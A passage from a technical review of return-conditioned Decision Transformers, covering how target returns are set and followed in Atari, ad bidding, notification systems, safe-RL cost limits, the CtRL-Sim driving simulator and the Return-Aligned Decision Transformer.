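| Amidar | 101.5 | 101.0 |
| Carnival | 2,214 | 2,987 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 |

They then repeated the test of cloning only the best episodes, using smaller models with 40 million parameters. Imitation improved when they kept only the top 10% of episodes for each game, but it still did worse than a Decision Transformer trained on everything. The Decision Transformer got worse without the weaker episodes. Chen and colleagues' similar Atari result may be due to a shortage of good episodes. That explanation is less likely here, with thousands of times more data, so the model probably does learn something useful from poor play.

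Lee and colleagues trained the large model only once because each run took eight days on 64 specialised chips. Five runs of the 40-million-parameter model averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the large differences.

### A degree of ambition

Tilting keeps the targets plausible without anybody having to know the game. In exchange, the operator sets a degree of ambition and no longer a score. In the example above, an operator who wants 40 has no good setting: a $\kappa$ of 4 makes 40 the most common target, but only 38% of the time. The operator could bypass the tilt and feed 40 to the network directly, since the actions still depend on the return. Lee and colleagues wanted expert play, used $\kappa = 10$ throughout, and did not compare requested with achieved returns. (CtRL-Sim, a later system for simulated driving,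 uses the same kind of tilt.)

The same $\kappa$ favors high returns more strongly in some games than in others. Raising the return by 10 multiplies its weight by $e^{10/12}$, or about 2.3. The best return therefore gets about 2.3 times the weight of the worst in a game where returns run from 0 to 10, but more than 4,000 times the weight in a game where they run from 0 to 100.

A strong tilt also magnifies small errors in the prediction. If the model in the example wrongly gave a return of 100 a probability of 0.1%, then with $\kappa = 10$ that return would become the target about 9% of the time. Lee and colleagues leave out the lowest-ranked returns when sampling, which may remove some of these errors but evidently not all. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) shows two games in which the tilted distribution puts weight on returns between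 60 and 100, although no recorded episode earned that much.

### The Target Return Optimizer

Tatematsu and Wachi keep the trained network and change only how it gets its target. They replace the assumed exponential with a count from each game's records. They label the last 10% of a DQN agent's episodes as expert and compute, for each return, the share of episodes with that return that carry the label:

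$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{expert} \mid R) \propto \frac{\text{expert episodes with return } R}{\text{all episodes with return } R}$$

In Time Pilot this share does rise roughly exponentially, but stops at a return well below 100. In Amidar it looks more like a bell curve, so the highest returns are not the most likely to come from an expert.

They also correct the network's predictions, which can differ a lot from the recorded returns. Over the first 20 steps of play, they measure the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when they match. They then set $\alpha = 1 + D$ and sample the target from

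$$\log P(R) = \log P_{\text{data}}(\text{expert} \mid R) + \frac{1}{\alpha} \log P_{\text{model}}(R) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \log P_{\text{data}}(R) + \text{const.}$$

If the predictions match the records, $\alpha$ is 1 and the last distribution has no effect. If $D$ is 1, the model and the records get equal weight. One weakness is that the counts appear to use whole-episode returns even late in a game, when less reward remains to be collected.

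They tested the method on 39 of the 41 games, with 50 episodes per game. The last two columns count games where the score changed by more than 10% from the original method:

| Method | Interquartile mean | Games improved | Games worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tilt | 1.35 | | |
| Corrected predictions only | 1.37 | 8 | 12 |
| Expert counts only | 1.61 | 12 | 9 |
| Both | 1.73 | 14 | 4 |

A score of 1 is human level. The full method raised the average score by 28% without retraining, and most of the gain came from counting experts separately for each game. The effect varied widely between games. Krull's score rose from 1.0 to 6.3, while Frostbite's fell from 0.50 to 0.19. With the original tilt, the model scored below random play in five of the 39 games, and it still did not beat random play in any of those five with the new targets.

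This works only if the records contain some expert play, and Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that defining "expert" as the end of training is debatable. They think minor changes would let the method produce medium-level play too, but leave this to future work. One could presumably label episodes from the middle of training instead. The operator would then choose a stage of the DQN agent's progress, which is closer to a skill level than $\kappa$ is.

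Other researchers have also replaced the hand-set target with a prediction. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) calls this the more practical approach and gives two more examples, Autotuned Decision Transformer and Reinformer. All these methods aim for high scores.

### Advertising auctions and notifications

There appears to be no published account of a commercial product that lets customers set a target return. Several companies have tested or deployed related models, mostly for automatic bidding, where software decides how much to offer for each chance to show an ad. The advertiser sets a budget, and often a limit on the cost of each sale or other "conversion". The software tries to get as many conversions as possible within those limits, so the advertiser has little reason to ask for a middling return.

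*Optimal Return-to-Go Guided Decision Transformer for Auto-Bidding in Advertisement* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared predicted targets with hand-set ones in simulated auctions. A Decision Transformer scored 28.0 after the researchers tried various targets by hand. The score rose to 32.7 when the model predicted a typical return and to 35.4 when it predicted a high one. Further training on good simulated episodes raised it to 37.0. Predicting a high return instead of a typical one helped much less in two variants of the test with different cost limits.

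Kuaishou has also tried a modified Decision Transformer on live auctions. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets the target automatically to the conversions expected for the same campaign on the previous day. In a five-day test against the company's existing Implicit Q-Learning system, conversions rose by 8.0% and spending by 0.8% in campaigns with only a budget. In campaigns with a cost limit, conversions rose by 3.6% and spending by 2.0%.

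Alibaba tested a return-conditioned diffusion model, which generates a whole plan by gradually removing noise. In *AIGB*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) scale recorded returns from 0 to 1 and set the target to 1. In a live test in February 2024, the value of sales was 2.81% higher than with Implicit Q-Learning. Offline, they also tried a target of 0, which should have produced bidding as bad as the worst in the records, but the score fell by only about a fifth. Requests for smoother spending, or for spending earlier or later in the day, worked well in offline tests and might be more useful to an advertiser than requests for a lower return.

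JD.com, an online retailer, has dropped the target altogether. In *TUGB*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that a good target is hard to set for unfamiliar traffic, where nobody knows the highest possible return. They train a transformer to imitate past bidding and then improve it by reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. JD.com now uses this system for all its search advertising.

LinkedIn comes closest to giving operators a target return, though the operators are its own staff. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to send a user a notification. The system can't use the normal run-time loop, which subtracts each reward from the target return before the next decision, because a user may not click until after that decision. Instead, the model predicts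 quantiles of the future return from the user's history, separately for each kind of reward, such as clicks and visits. The 0.75 quantile is the value the return should stay below 75% of the time. In the three-return example, the 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles are 10, 40 and 70.

Staff choose a quantile for each reward and can change it without retraining the model. In a series of live tests, the click rate rose consistently as the quantile requested for clicks increased. This is evidence that staff can control the direction of change, but the tests did not check whether users' returns matched the predicted ones. Like $\kappa$, a quantile sets the target relative to what is plausible, but it is easier to understand and adapts to each user. In week-long tests on 2% of users, the best version increased visits to the site by 0.72% and sent 1.68% fewer notifications than the previous system, which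 used Conservative Q-Learning.

Live tests matter because offline ones can give a false impression of control. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, trained a Decision Transformer on film ratings to predict the genre a user would choose next. The target was the sum of the user's next 20 ratings. Raising all 20 targets in the model's context from low to high increased the share of crime films among its predictions by 23.6 percentage points. Raising only the current target, which is closer to what an operator could do, increased it by 1.8 points. When the predicted genre matched the user's actual choice, the average rating changed by only 0.004 stars. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, the target had almost no effect on the predictions. Wang used only logged data and did not run the usual loop of acting and subtracting rewards, so these results don't show that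 a live recommender would ignore its target.

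## Constrained Decision Transformer and CtRL-Sim: separate targets for reward and harm

A single return combines harm with everything else in the reward function, so a clinician in EpiCare, the simulated clinic, can't ask specifically for fewer adverse events. Some newer systems record harm separately from reward and accept a target for each.

Suppose that in the two-step game, taking 3 points also does one unit of harm, while taking 0 or 1 does none:

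| Return | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |

An operator can now ask for 4 points and 1 unit of harm. But a request for 4 points and no harm is impossible to meet, because the best harmless score is 2. The nearest recorded episodes have either 4 points with 1 unit of harm or 2 points with none. Ordinary training doesn't teach the model which target to prioritize when it can't meet both.

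### A reward target and a cost limit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a model that gives up the reward. Research on safe reinforcement learning calls the harm a cost, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \kappa$$

where $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $\kappa$ is the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer has one more token per step than the original, the cost-to-go. In training, this is the cost that the recorded agent went on to incur. At run time it starts at the operator's limit and falls by each cost incurred, just as the return-to-go falls by each reward.

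To handle impossible pairs, Liu and colleagues add relabelled episodes to the training data. For the request "4 points, no harm", the procedure is:

1. Find the highest-scoring recorded episode within the limit, which is 1 + 1.
2. Copy it, and add 2 to every return-to-go, so that the copy starts at 4.
3. Train on the copy along with the real episodes.

The model learns to respond to this request by taking 1 point twice. It scores 2, which is 2 points less than requested, but does no harm. The full method draws many such pairs of reward and harm targets at random, always with a return above the best one recorded at that level of harm. The priority of safety over reward comes entirely from these added examples, because the loss still trains the model only to predict actions accurately and to keep its choice of action somewhat random.

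### Five robot tasks

The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast down a corridor, and each step outside the corridor or above a speed limit counts as one violation. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the safe region, and each step outside that region counts as one violation. The limit was 10 violations per episode, and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps.

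The table gives averages over the five tasks. A reward of 100 is the best in the data, and a cost of 1 is the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83 | 0.72 | 5 |
| The same without relabelled episodes | 85 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86 | 4.42 | 0 |
| Clone only the safe episodes | 71 | 0.39 | 5 |
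| CPQ (value-based) | 76 | 2.84 | 3 |
| BCQ-Lag (value-based) | 79 | 2.67 | 0 |

The model that only added a cost token broke the cost limit on every task, and on Car-Run its cost was nearly twelve times the limit. Cloning the safe episodes stayed within the limit but earned 12 points less reward.

Liu and colleagues then varied the requests without retraining. When they held the reward target fixed and raised the cost limit, the average cost rose with the limit but stayed below it, levelling off once the limit exceeded any cost in the data. When they instead fixed the limit and raised the reward target, the achieved reward climbed and then levelled off, and the cost stayed within the limit. Without the relabelled episodes, the cost kept climbing until it exceeded the limit, so asking for high reward can override an unchanged cost limit.

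These tests were easier than most because the data covered a wide range of the rewards and costs that could be requested. Liu and colleagues recorded an agent while gradually loosening its cost limit, then removed some examples of the most common combinations of reward and cost.

They also tested whether lucky episodes could mislead the relabelling step, since one fluke with high reward and low cost might become the example for many impossible requests. They simulated these flukes by giving false low costs to up to 2% of the high-cost episodes in Drone-Run. Spreading the requests over several good episodes, instead of only the best one, kept the cost within the limit at every level of contamination. Discarding episodes with rare combinations of reward and cost failed at 2% contamination, where the cost reached 1.32 times the limit, and it also removed some genuine episodes.

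### What a limit of 10 promises

The limit applies to average harm per episode, so an agent that does no harm in nine episodes and 100 units in the tenth stays within a limit of 10. Liu and colleagues say that their method has no rigorous safety guarantee and that avoiding violations altogether is still difficult. The method also needs to observe harm immediately to subtract it from the target, which it can't do for a side effect that appears a month after treatment.

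A wider test went much worse. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the model on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded robot and driving episodes. It kept its average cost within the limits on only 19. They also counted successes at different limits, with CAPS, their own value-based method, alongside. The number in brackets is the limit for the 21 tasks from one of the three simulators:

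| Cost limit | Constrained Decision Transformer | CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10) | 11 of 38 | 18 of 38 |
| 10 (20) | 16 of 38 | 28 of 38 |
| 20 (40) | 20 of 38 | 33 of 38 |
| 40 (80) | 25 of 38 | 33 of 38 |

Both methods do worst at the tightest limits, which presumably matter most to an operator. Scarce data is one likely reason. *SaFormer* (2023), a similar sequence model, kept to 11 of 12 limits on the HalfCheetah recordings. Its one failure was at the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, where only about 20 of the 202 episodes stayed under that limit.

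Requesting both a return and a cost makes coverage worse. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of targets. The possible miss again grows with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the share of recorded episodes that match both the requested return and the requested cost. If a tenth of the episodes have the right return, a tenth have the right cost, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred has both. Episodes with high reward and low cost are usually rarer than that, since the most rewarding episodes tend to be the most harmful.

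As printed, the cost half of the theorem limits only how far the cost can fall below its target, which is harmless. The proof probably also limits how far the cost can exceed the target, as the original proof does.

### Value-based safety

Most value-based methods build the limit into training. They learn one value function for reward and another for cost, and train the policy to maximise

$$Q^{\text{reward}}(s,a) - \lambda\, Q^{\text{cost}}(s,a)$$

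Training raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The final policy suits only that limit, so changing the limit requires retraining.

Retraining for each limit doesn't reliably keep the agent within it, either. Liu and colleagues point out that if a network overestimates every reward by the same amount, the best action doesn't change. An error in the cost estimate matters more, because training compares that estimate with a fixed number. A slightly low estimate makes the agent unsafe, and a slightly high one makes it needlessly cautious. In Bai and colleagues' results, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on 26 of 34 DSRL tasks and CPQ on 14, although both were trained separately for each limit.

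CAPS avoids the retraining. It learns the two value functions and, in its simplest form, two policies: one maximises reward and ignores cost, and the other minimises cost and ignores reward. At each step both policies propose an action. The agent keeps the proposals that satisfy

$$\text{cost so far} + Q^{\text{cost}}(s,a) \le \kappa$$

and takes the one with the highest reward value. If neither passes, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost. In the two-step game with a limit of 1, the agent takes 3 first, since it can still avoid any further harm. Another 3 would bring the harm to 2, so the cautious policy chooses the second move. That policy doesn't care whether it takes 0 or 1, so the final score is 3 or 4.

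Chemingui and colleagues prove that, if the cost estimates are perfect and the environment is deterministic, CAPS keeps the expected cost within the limit wherever this is possible. Randomness in the environment adds an error that grows with the length of the episode. The version of CAPS built on Implicit Q-Learning kept to the limits on 34 of the 38 tasks in the main comparison. The operator can change the limit freely but can't ask for a moderate reward, because the agent maximises reward among the actions it estimates will stay within the limit.

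Another exception is constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC). According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its policy and value functions both take the constraint as an input.

### Treating the limit as a limit

The Constrained Decision Transformer has trouble partly because it treats a harm limit as a target to match instead of a maximum. Suppose an operator of the two-step game asks for 2 points and allows 1 unit of harm. Playing 1 + 1 satisfies this request, but its recorded harm is 0, so no training example has the labels 2 and 1. The relabelled episodes don't help, because they cover only returns that are too high to achieve within the limit.

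Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by relabelling every safe episode. They choose a limit, discard the episodes that exceed it, and raise the cost-to-go throughout each remaining episode by a constant so that it starts at the limit. With a limit of 1, the episode 1 + 1 now counts as an example of "2 points, at most 1 unit of harm". Their model kept to the limits on 35 of 38 tasks. But they filter and relabel the data for one limit, so the method loses the run-time control that made the sequence model attractive.

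Bai and colleagues keep that control with RCDT, a model that gives more training weight to episodes with high reward and little harm. It also uses two value functions, one to push the policy towards rewarding actions and one to penalise harmful ones. A single RCDT model handled three limits per task and exceeded them on 5 of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. TraC, which sorts episodes into good and bad and trains separately for each limit, exceeded them on 4 tasks but earned less reward.

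The 34 tasks exclude the full benchmark's four "Button" tasks. In Chemingui and colleagues' tests, the Constrained Decision Transformer incurred about three times the permitted cost on those four, so RCDT's results might be worse if they were included. Both groups also average each task's cost over three limits, so an agent can pass on average while exceeding the strictest limit.

Several limits at once are harder still. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, set two or three limits per task: one on collisions or leaving the safe area, one on driving too fast, and in most tasks one on driving too slowly. CORMA has a separate small network for each limit, which predicts the return that is achievable under that limit alone. A further network weights the predictions, and the system multiplies them together to get a reward target. For bell curves with means $\mu_i$, variances $\sigma_i^2$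 and weights $w_i$, the combined mean is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i w_i / \sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the collision network predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the speed network predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the target is 56, much closer to the speed network's prediction because its standard deviation is smaller. The target is still above 50, so the formula compromises between the two predictions instead of strictly applying the tightest limit.

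CORMA stayed within every limit on all ten tasks, while a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer with several cost tokens exceeded at least one limit on nine. CAPS and CCAC each failed on three. On a drone task, CORMA stayed within combinations of limits that were not used in its training. Its margins were thin, with the worst cost on each task between 89% and 98% of the limit. The operator sets only the limits, and CORMA sets the reward target.

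This table collects the failures. The rows come from different sets of tasks and limits, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | New limit without retraining? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 19 of 38 | Yes | Chemingui and colleagues |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 11 of 34 | Yes | Bai and colleagues |
| CAPS | 4 of 38 | Yes | Chemingui and colleagues |
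| Boundary-to-Region | 3 of 38 | No | Su and colleagues |
| RCDT | 5 of 34 | Yes | Bai and colleagues |
| CORMA | 0 of 10 | Yes | Ni and colleagues |

### CtRL-Sim: bad drivers on request

Operators sometimes want agents that cause more harm, as when developers of self-driving cars need dangerous drivers in simulated traffic. Replaying recorded traffic is a poor substitute because recorded cars don't react to the car under test. In *CtRL-Sim*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024) ran 134,150 real traffic scenes from Waymo through a simulator to calculate rewards, then trained a return-conditioned transformer on the results.

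CtRL-Sim gives each vehicle three returns. The first rewards coming within a metre of the vehicle's recorded destination. The second subtracts 10 for every step in contact with another vehicle and adds up to 1 per step for keeping its distance. The third does the same for the edge of the road. As in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the model predicts a distribution over returns and the user tilts it towards high or low values, but CtRL-Sim has a separate coefficient for each return. A negative coefficient favours low returns, so a user can ask for a driver who heads for the destination but is careless about other cars.

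The collision return depends on a car's distance from its nearest neighbour as well as on crashes. Over an 80-step test, a car that stays 15 metres from its nearest neighbour earns 80 points, and one that stays 3 metres away earns 16. That 64-point difference is larger than the penalty for six steps of contact. A request for a low collision return could therefore produce tailgating instead of a crash.

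Rowe and colleagues first tested ordinary driving, with up to eight controlled vehicles per scene. Without tilting, 5.8% of the vehicles hit another vehicle. A tilting coefficient of +10 on all three returns lowered this to 5.3% and made the driving very slightly more realistic. A Decision Transformer with the maximum return as its target also had a collision rate of 5.3%, but its vehicles ended up about 3 metres from their recorded final positions, compared with 2 metres for CtRL-Sim.

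CtRL-Sim then varied each coefficient from −25 to 25 for one vehicle while the surrounding traffic was replayed. The rates of collisions, driving off the road and reaching the destination all changed fairly steadily in the expected direction. But a user who wants collisions in 20% of scenes still has to find the right setting by trial and error.

The recordings contain mostly normal driving, so the model had few crashes to learn from. Rowe and colleagues therefore trained it further on a mix of 3,577 simulated scenes, about 60% of which ended in a collision, and an equal number of ordinary ones. The simulated scenes came from CAT, an existing program that plans a collision course in advance. At a coefficient of −25, the model caused 2.1 times as many collisions as it had before the additional training.

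In the last test, one adversarial driver faced a driving program in 1,000 scenes. The realism column shows how far the simulated distributions of speed, turning, acceleration and gaps between vehicles are from the real ones, so lower is better.

| Adversary | Coefficient | Scenes with a collision | Distance from real driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtRL-Sim | −10 | 10.0% | 10.8 |
| CtRL-Sim | +10 | 8.7% | 10.3 |
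| CtRL-Sim after crash training | −10 | 33.8% | 17.4 |
| CtRL-Sim after crash training | +10 | 18.5% | 12.6 |
| CtRL-Sim after crash training | +50 | 12.8% | 15.6 |
| CAT | none | 61.4% | 18.7 |

Before the crash training, switching from +10 to −10 changed the collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Afterwards, the same switch changed it by 15 points, with some loss of realism. CAT caused far more collisions, but it can't react or adjust how aggressive it is. In a study, 24 participants judged CtRL-Sim's adversary more realistic in 123 pairs of scenes and CAT's in 69, with 79 ties.

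Rowe and colleagues write that the retrained model largely keeps its ability to drive well, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. At +50, its most careful setting here, the retrained model collided in 12.8% of scenes, more often than the original model did at −10. Retraining on the extra crashes widened the range of behaviour that a user can request, but it also made the careful end of that range more dangerous.

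## Return-Aligned Decision Transformer: making the network attend to the target

CtRL-Sim gets much of its control from adding simulated crashes to its training data, and the Constrained Decision Transformer from adding relabelled episodes. Tanaka and colleagues kept the training data unchanged and looked for a fault in the network. They released their paper in 2024, published a revised version in 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

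### An ant that doesn't slow down

"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" trained a Decision Transformer on the medium-replay recordings of Ant, the four-legged robot, which contain a wide range of returns. It ran 100 episodes at each of several targets and plotted the average return-to-go at every step. The return-to-go should end at zero, but for every target it fell almost in a straight line and finished far below zero. On average, the ant earned much more than the operator had asked for.

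We learn more from the straight line than from the final miss. Suppose an ant earns 4 points per step for 1,000 steps, and the operator has asked for 1,000 points. The return-to-go reaches zero at step 250 and −3,000 at the end. If the model had only started too fast, it could have slowed down as the return-to-go shrank, and the line would have flattened out. A straight line means the ant kept the same pace while the input that should control its pace changed by 4,000 points.

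### How states crowd out the return

Attention is the only part of a Decision Transformer that moves information between tokens. The model predicts the action from the output at the current state's token, so the target return can affect the action only if attention carries it to that token, directly or through another token.

The weights in an attention layer can't be negative, and they sum to 1. With a context of 20 steps, the current state can draw on 59 tokens: 20 returns-to-go, 20 states (including itself) and 19 actions. If all of them match the query equally well, the returns get about a third of the weight. Now suppose that states are useful for predicting actions, and training raises each state's match score by 3. The exponential in the attention formula turns this into a factor of about 20:

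| Tokens | Weight with equal scores | Weight when states score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 returns-to-go | 34% | 5% |
| 20 states | 34% | 91% |
| 19 actions | 32% | 4% |

The match scores of the returns are the same in both columns. They lose most of their weight only because the states gain it.

Tanaka and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in the trained ant model. When they averaged the first attention layer's weights over an episode, most of the weight went to states and hardly any to returns. They concluded that information about the target is nearly lost before it reaches the part of the network that predicts the action.

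### How far to trust attention scores

A small weight doesn't have to mean a small influence. The layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a long value vector can make up for a low weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij} = w_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

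The fraction compares the lengths of the value vector and the output. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they are more than 90° apart, in which case the token makes the output shorter. In the example above, the returns have 5% of the weight, but if their value vectors were 20 times as long as those of the states and pointed the same way, they would contribute about as much as the states.

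Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested several measures of token importance on four language models by deleting the tokens each measure ranked highest and checking how much the predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst guide. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, where the attention a token receives doesn't reliably predict whether the model needs it. Earlier, Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction in language tasks. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. None of these studies tested Decision Transformers, but they suffice to make a plot of first-layer weights weak evidence by itself. Later layers could also pick up what the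 first one misses.

Altering a trained network gives better evidence. Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, wanted to know whether models trained on different robots could share weights. As part of this, they removed the attention step from trained models entirely, so that the target could no longer reach the action at all. These are the D4RL scores before and after:

| Recordings | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
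|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40.4 → 40.8 | 76.4 → 52.2 | 75.3 → 74.3 |
| Medium-expert | 88.6 → 41.5 | 108.3 → 74.1 | 109.4 → 86.9 |
| Expert | 89.9 → 90.1 | 108.8 → 68.8 | 109.4 → 109.8 |

On halfcheetah-medium, the model did just as well without the target. On the medium-expert recordings, it lost half its score and fell to about the level of the medium runner, presumably because it had no signal for which of the two runners to imitate. So a Decision Transformer can rely heavily on attention when the recordings mix two levels of skill. But removing attention also removes the memory of earlier steps, which probably explains some of the losses. Hopper's score, for example, fell even on expert recordings, where there is little difference in skill for the target to indicate.

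*Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported lower first-layer attention weights on the returns in a model trained on hopper-medium. To isolate the return's effect, Kim and colleagues then set every return-to-go to zero while the model was running, and its score fell only slightly. A return-to-go of zero sets a target of earning nothing more, so an agent that followed its target should have done very badly.

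These experiments support the claim that Decision Transformers often make little use of the target, but they don't establish that low attention is the cause. Attention may be low because the return-to-go does little to help the model predict the recorded actions, so training gives it little weight. One way to find out is to give the return its own path through the network, keep the recordings and the loss the same, and see whether the error falls.

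### Two separate paths for the target

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer does this by taking the returns-to-go out of the main sequence. In each layer, states and actions first attend to one another as usual, and then two new components reintroduce the returns.

The Sequence Return Aligner is another attention step, in which the queries come from the states and actions but the keys and values come only from the returns. For a state or action token $x_i$, it computes

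$$z_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $j$ runs over the returns-to-go in the context, up to the same step. The weights still sum to 1, but the returns now compete only with each other, so a useful state can't take weight away from them. The network then adds the result to the token:

$$\lambda_i = W[z_i;\, x_i] + b, \qquad x_i' = x_i + (1 + \lambda_i) \odot z_i$$

Here $[z_i;\, x_i]$ is the two lists joined end to end, and $W$ and $b$ are learned, starting from zero. This means $\lambda_i$ also starts at zero, so the network begins by simply adding $z_i$. During training, $\lambda_i$ adjusts how strongly each feature of the return information counts.

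The Stepwise Return Aligner uses only the return-to-go from the token's own step. Two small networks turn it into a scale $\gamma_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$, which then modify the state or action token:

$$x_j'' = (1 + \gamma_j) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(x_j') + \beta_j$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers in a token to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If one of them is then 1.2 and there is no shift, multiplying it by $1 + \gamma$ gives 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.6 when $\gamma = -0.5$. Because $\gamma$ depends on the target, a change in the target can change every feature of the current state before the model picks an action. This is close to the gating that Srivastava and colleagues used in 2019 to make sure the command influenced their networks' output.

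Training could still produce a network whose actions don't depend on the target, for instance if $\lambda_i$ is −1, which cancels $z_i$, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constant. Tanaka and colleagues plot the weights in the new attention step, which all go to returns, but the design guarantees that, so the plot isn't evidence that the model follows its target. The Sequence Return Aligner changes the starting point, so that training begins with an open path from the return to the action.

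The extra components raised the time for 10,000 training updates from 363 to 466 seconds and increased memory use by about 13%. Yang and Zhang object to the "substantial computational and parameter overhead", but for models this small, 28% more training time seems acceptable if the control is much better.

### Twelve robot datasets and four games

The sweep covered four robots, with three datasets each, and four Atari games, with seven evenly spaced targets that run from 0 to 100 on Tanaka and colleagues' own scale. These three results show how much the benefit varied:

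| Task | Error of Decision Transformer | Error of Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

An agent that always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6, the lowest possible for a constant score. The new ant model, with an error of 3.5, has real control over its return. The original, at 23.2, did only a little better than the constant agent. Its return must have risen somewhat with the target, because a constant return couldn't give an error below 28.6, although Tanaka and colleagues describe it as constant. On halfcheetah-medium, both models did worse than the constant agent. Qbert had the largest absolute improvement, with the average error falling from nearly twice the range of targets to two fifths of it, but that is still too large for an operator who wants a particular skill level.

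Averaged over all the tasks, the error fell by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari. The paper's introduction instead gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these appear to be the error that remained, since subtracting them from 100 gives almost the same reductions as the detailed results. The Atari average depends heavily on Qbert because the errors there were so large. The reductions for the four individual games were 45%, 49%, 78% and 51%, which average 56%.

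To find out which parts of the design matter, Tanaka and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives the remaining error as a share of the original Decision Transformer's:

| Task | Both aligners | Sequence aligner only | Sequence aligner without $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
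| Breakout | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pong | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Qbert | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Seaquest | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The ant figure of 0.15 matches the fall from 23.2 to 3.5, so the robot rows probably come from the medium-replay recordings, which suit the method well. A separate attention step alone did surprisingly little for the robots. Most of the improvement came after adding the adjustable $\lambda$ and the Stepwise Return Aligner. If the only problem had been that states reduced the attention weight on returns, the results in the last column should be much better.

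On the games, the Stepwise Return Aligner alone left 91% of the error on Pong and 95% on Seaquest, so the Sequence Return Aligner matters more there. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that looking further back at past returns helps when rewards are rare. However, the contribution of each component differs between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the Sequence Return Aligner, with its scaling, cut the original error on Hopper by about 45%, compared with 7% in the table.

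The better control doesn't seem to reduce peak performance. When Tanaka and colleagues asked for the highest possible score, the new model matched or beat earlier Decision Transformers. In a later, less favourable comparison, Yang and Zhang found marked target errors in every earlier variant they tested, including this one.

### Why halfcheetah-medium barely improved

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor results on halfcheetah-medium and ant-medium to the datasets' extremely lopsided return distributions. Nearly all episodes in halfcheetah-medium have a raw return close to 4,770, or about 4.8 points per step. In almost every episode, the return-to-go therefore falls from about 4,770 at the start to about 2,385 halfway through and zero at the end. It tracks the time step, which the model already receives as an input. The robot also runs in much the same way throughout, so the return-to-go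 barely helps the model predict the next action.

Suppose an operator asks for 2,385 at the start. That number appears thousands of times in the training data, nearly always in the middle of an episode, with the robot running at its usual speed. Running at the usual speed is therefore a reasonable prediction, but it earns twice the requested return. Giving the target wider or more direct paths through the network can't fix this, because the loss rewards only predicting recorded actions, and the recordings hardly ever show the robot running slowly to earn less. Lawson and Qureshi's result for the same dataset, where removing attention made no difference, fits this explanation.

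Low attention to the return is therefore probably a cause of missed targets on varied recordings like ant-medium-replay, where changing the network removed 85% of the error. On narrow recordings it's more likely a symptom, because there was little to learn from the return. This is how the coverage condition in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem shows up in practice.

### Decision ConvFormer and a single return token

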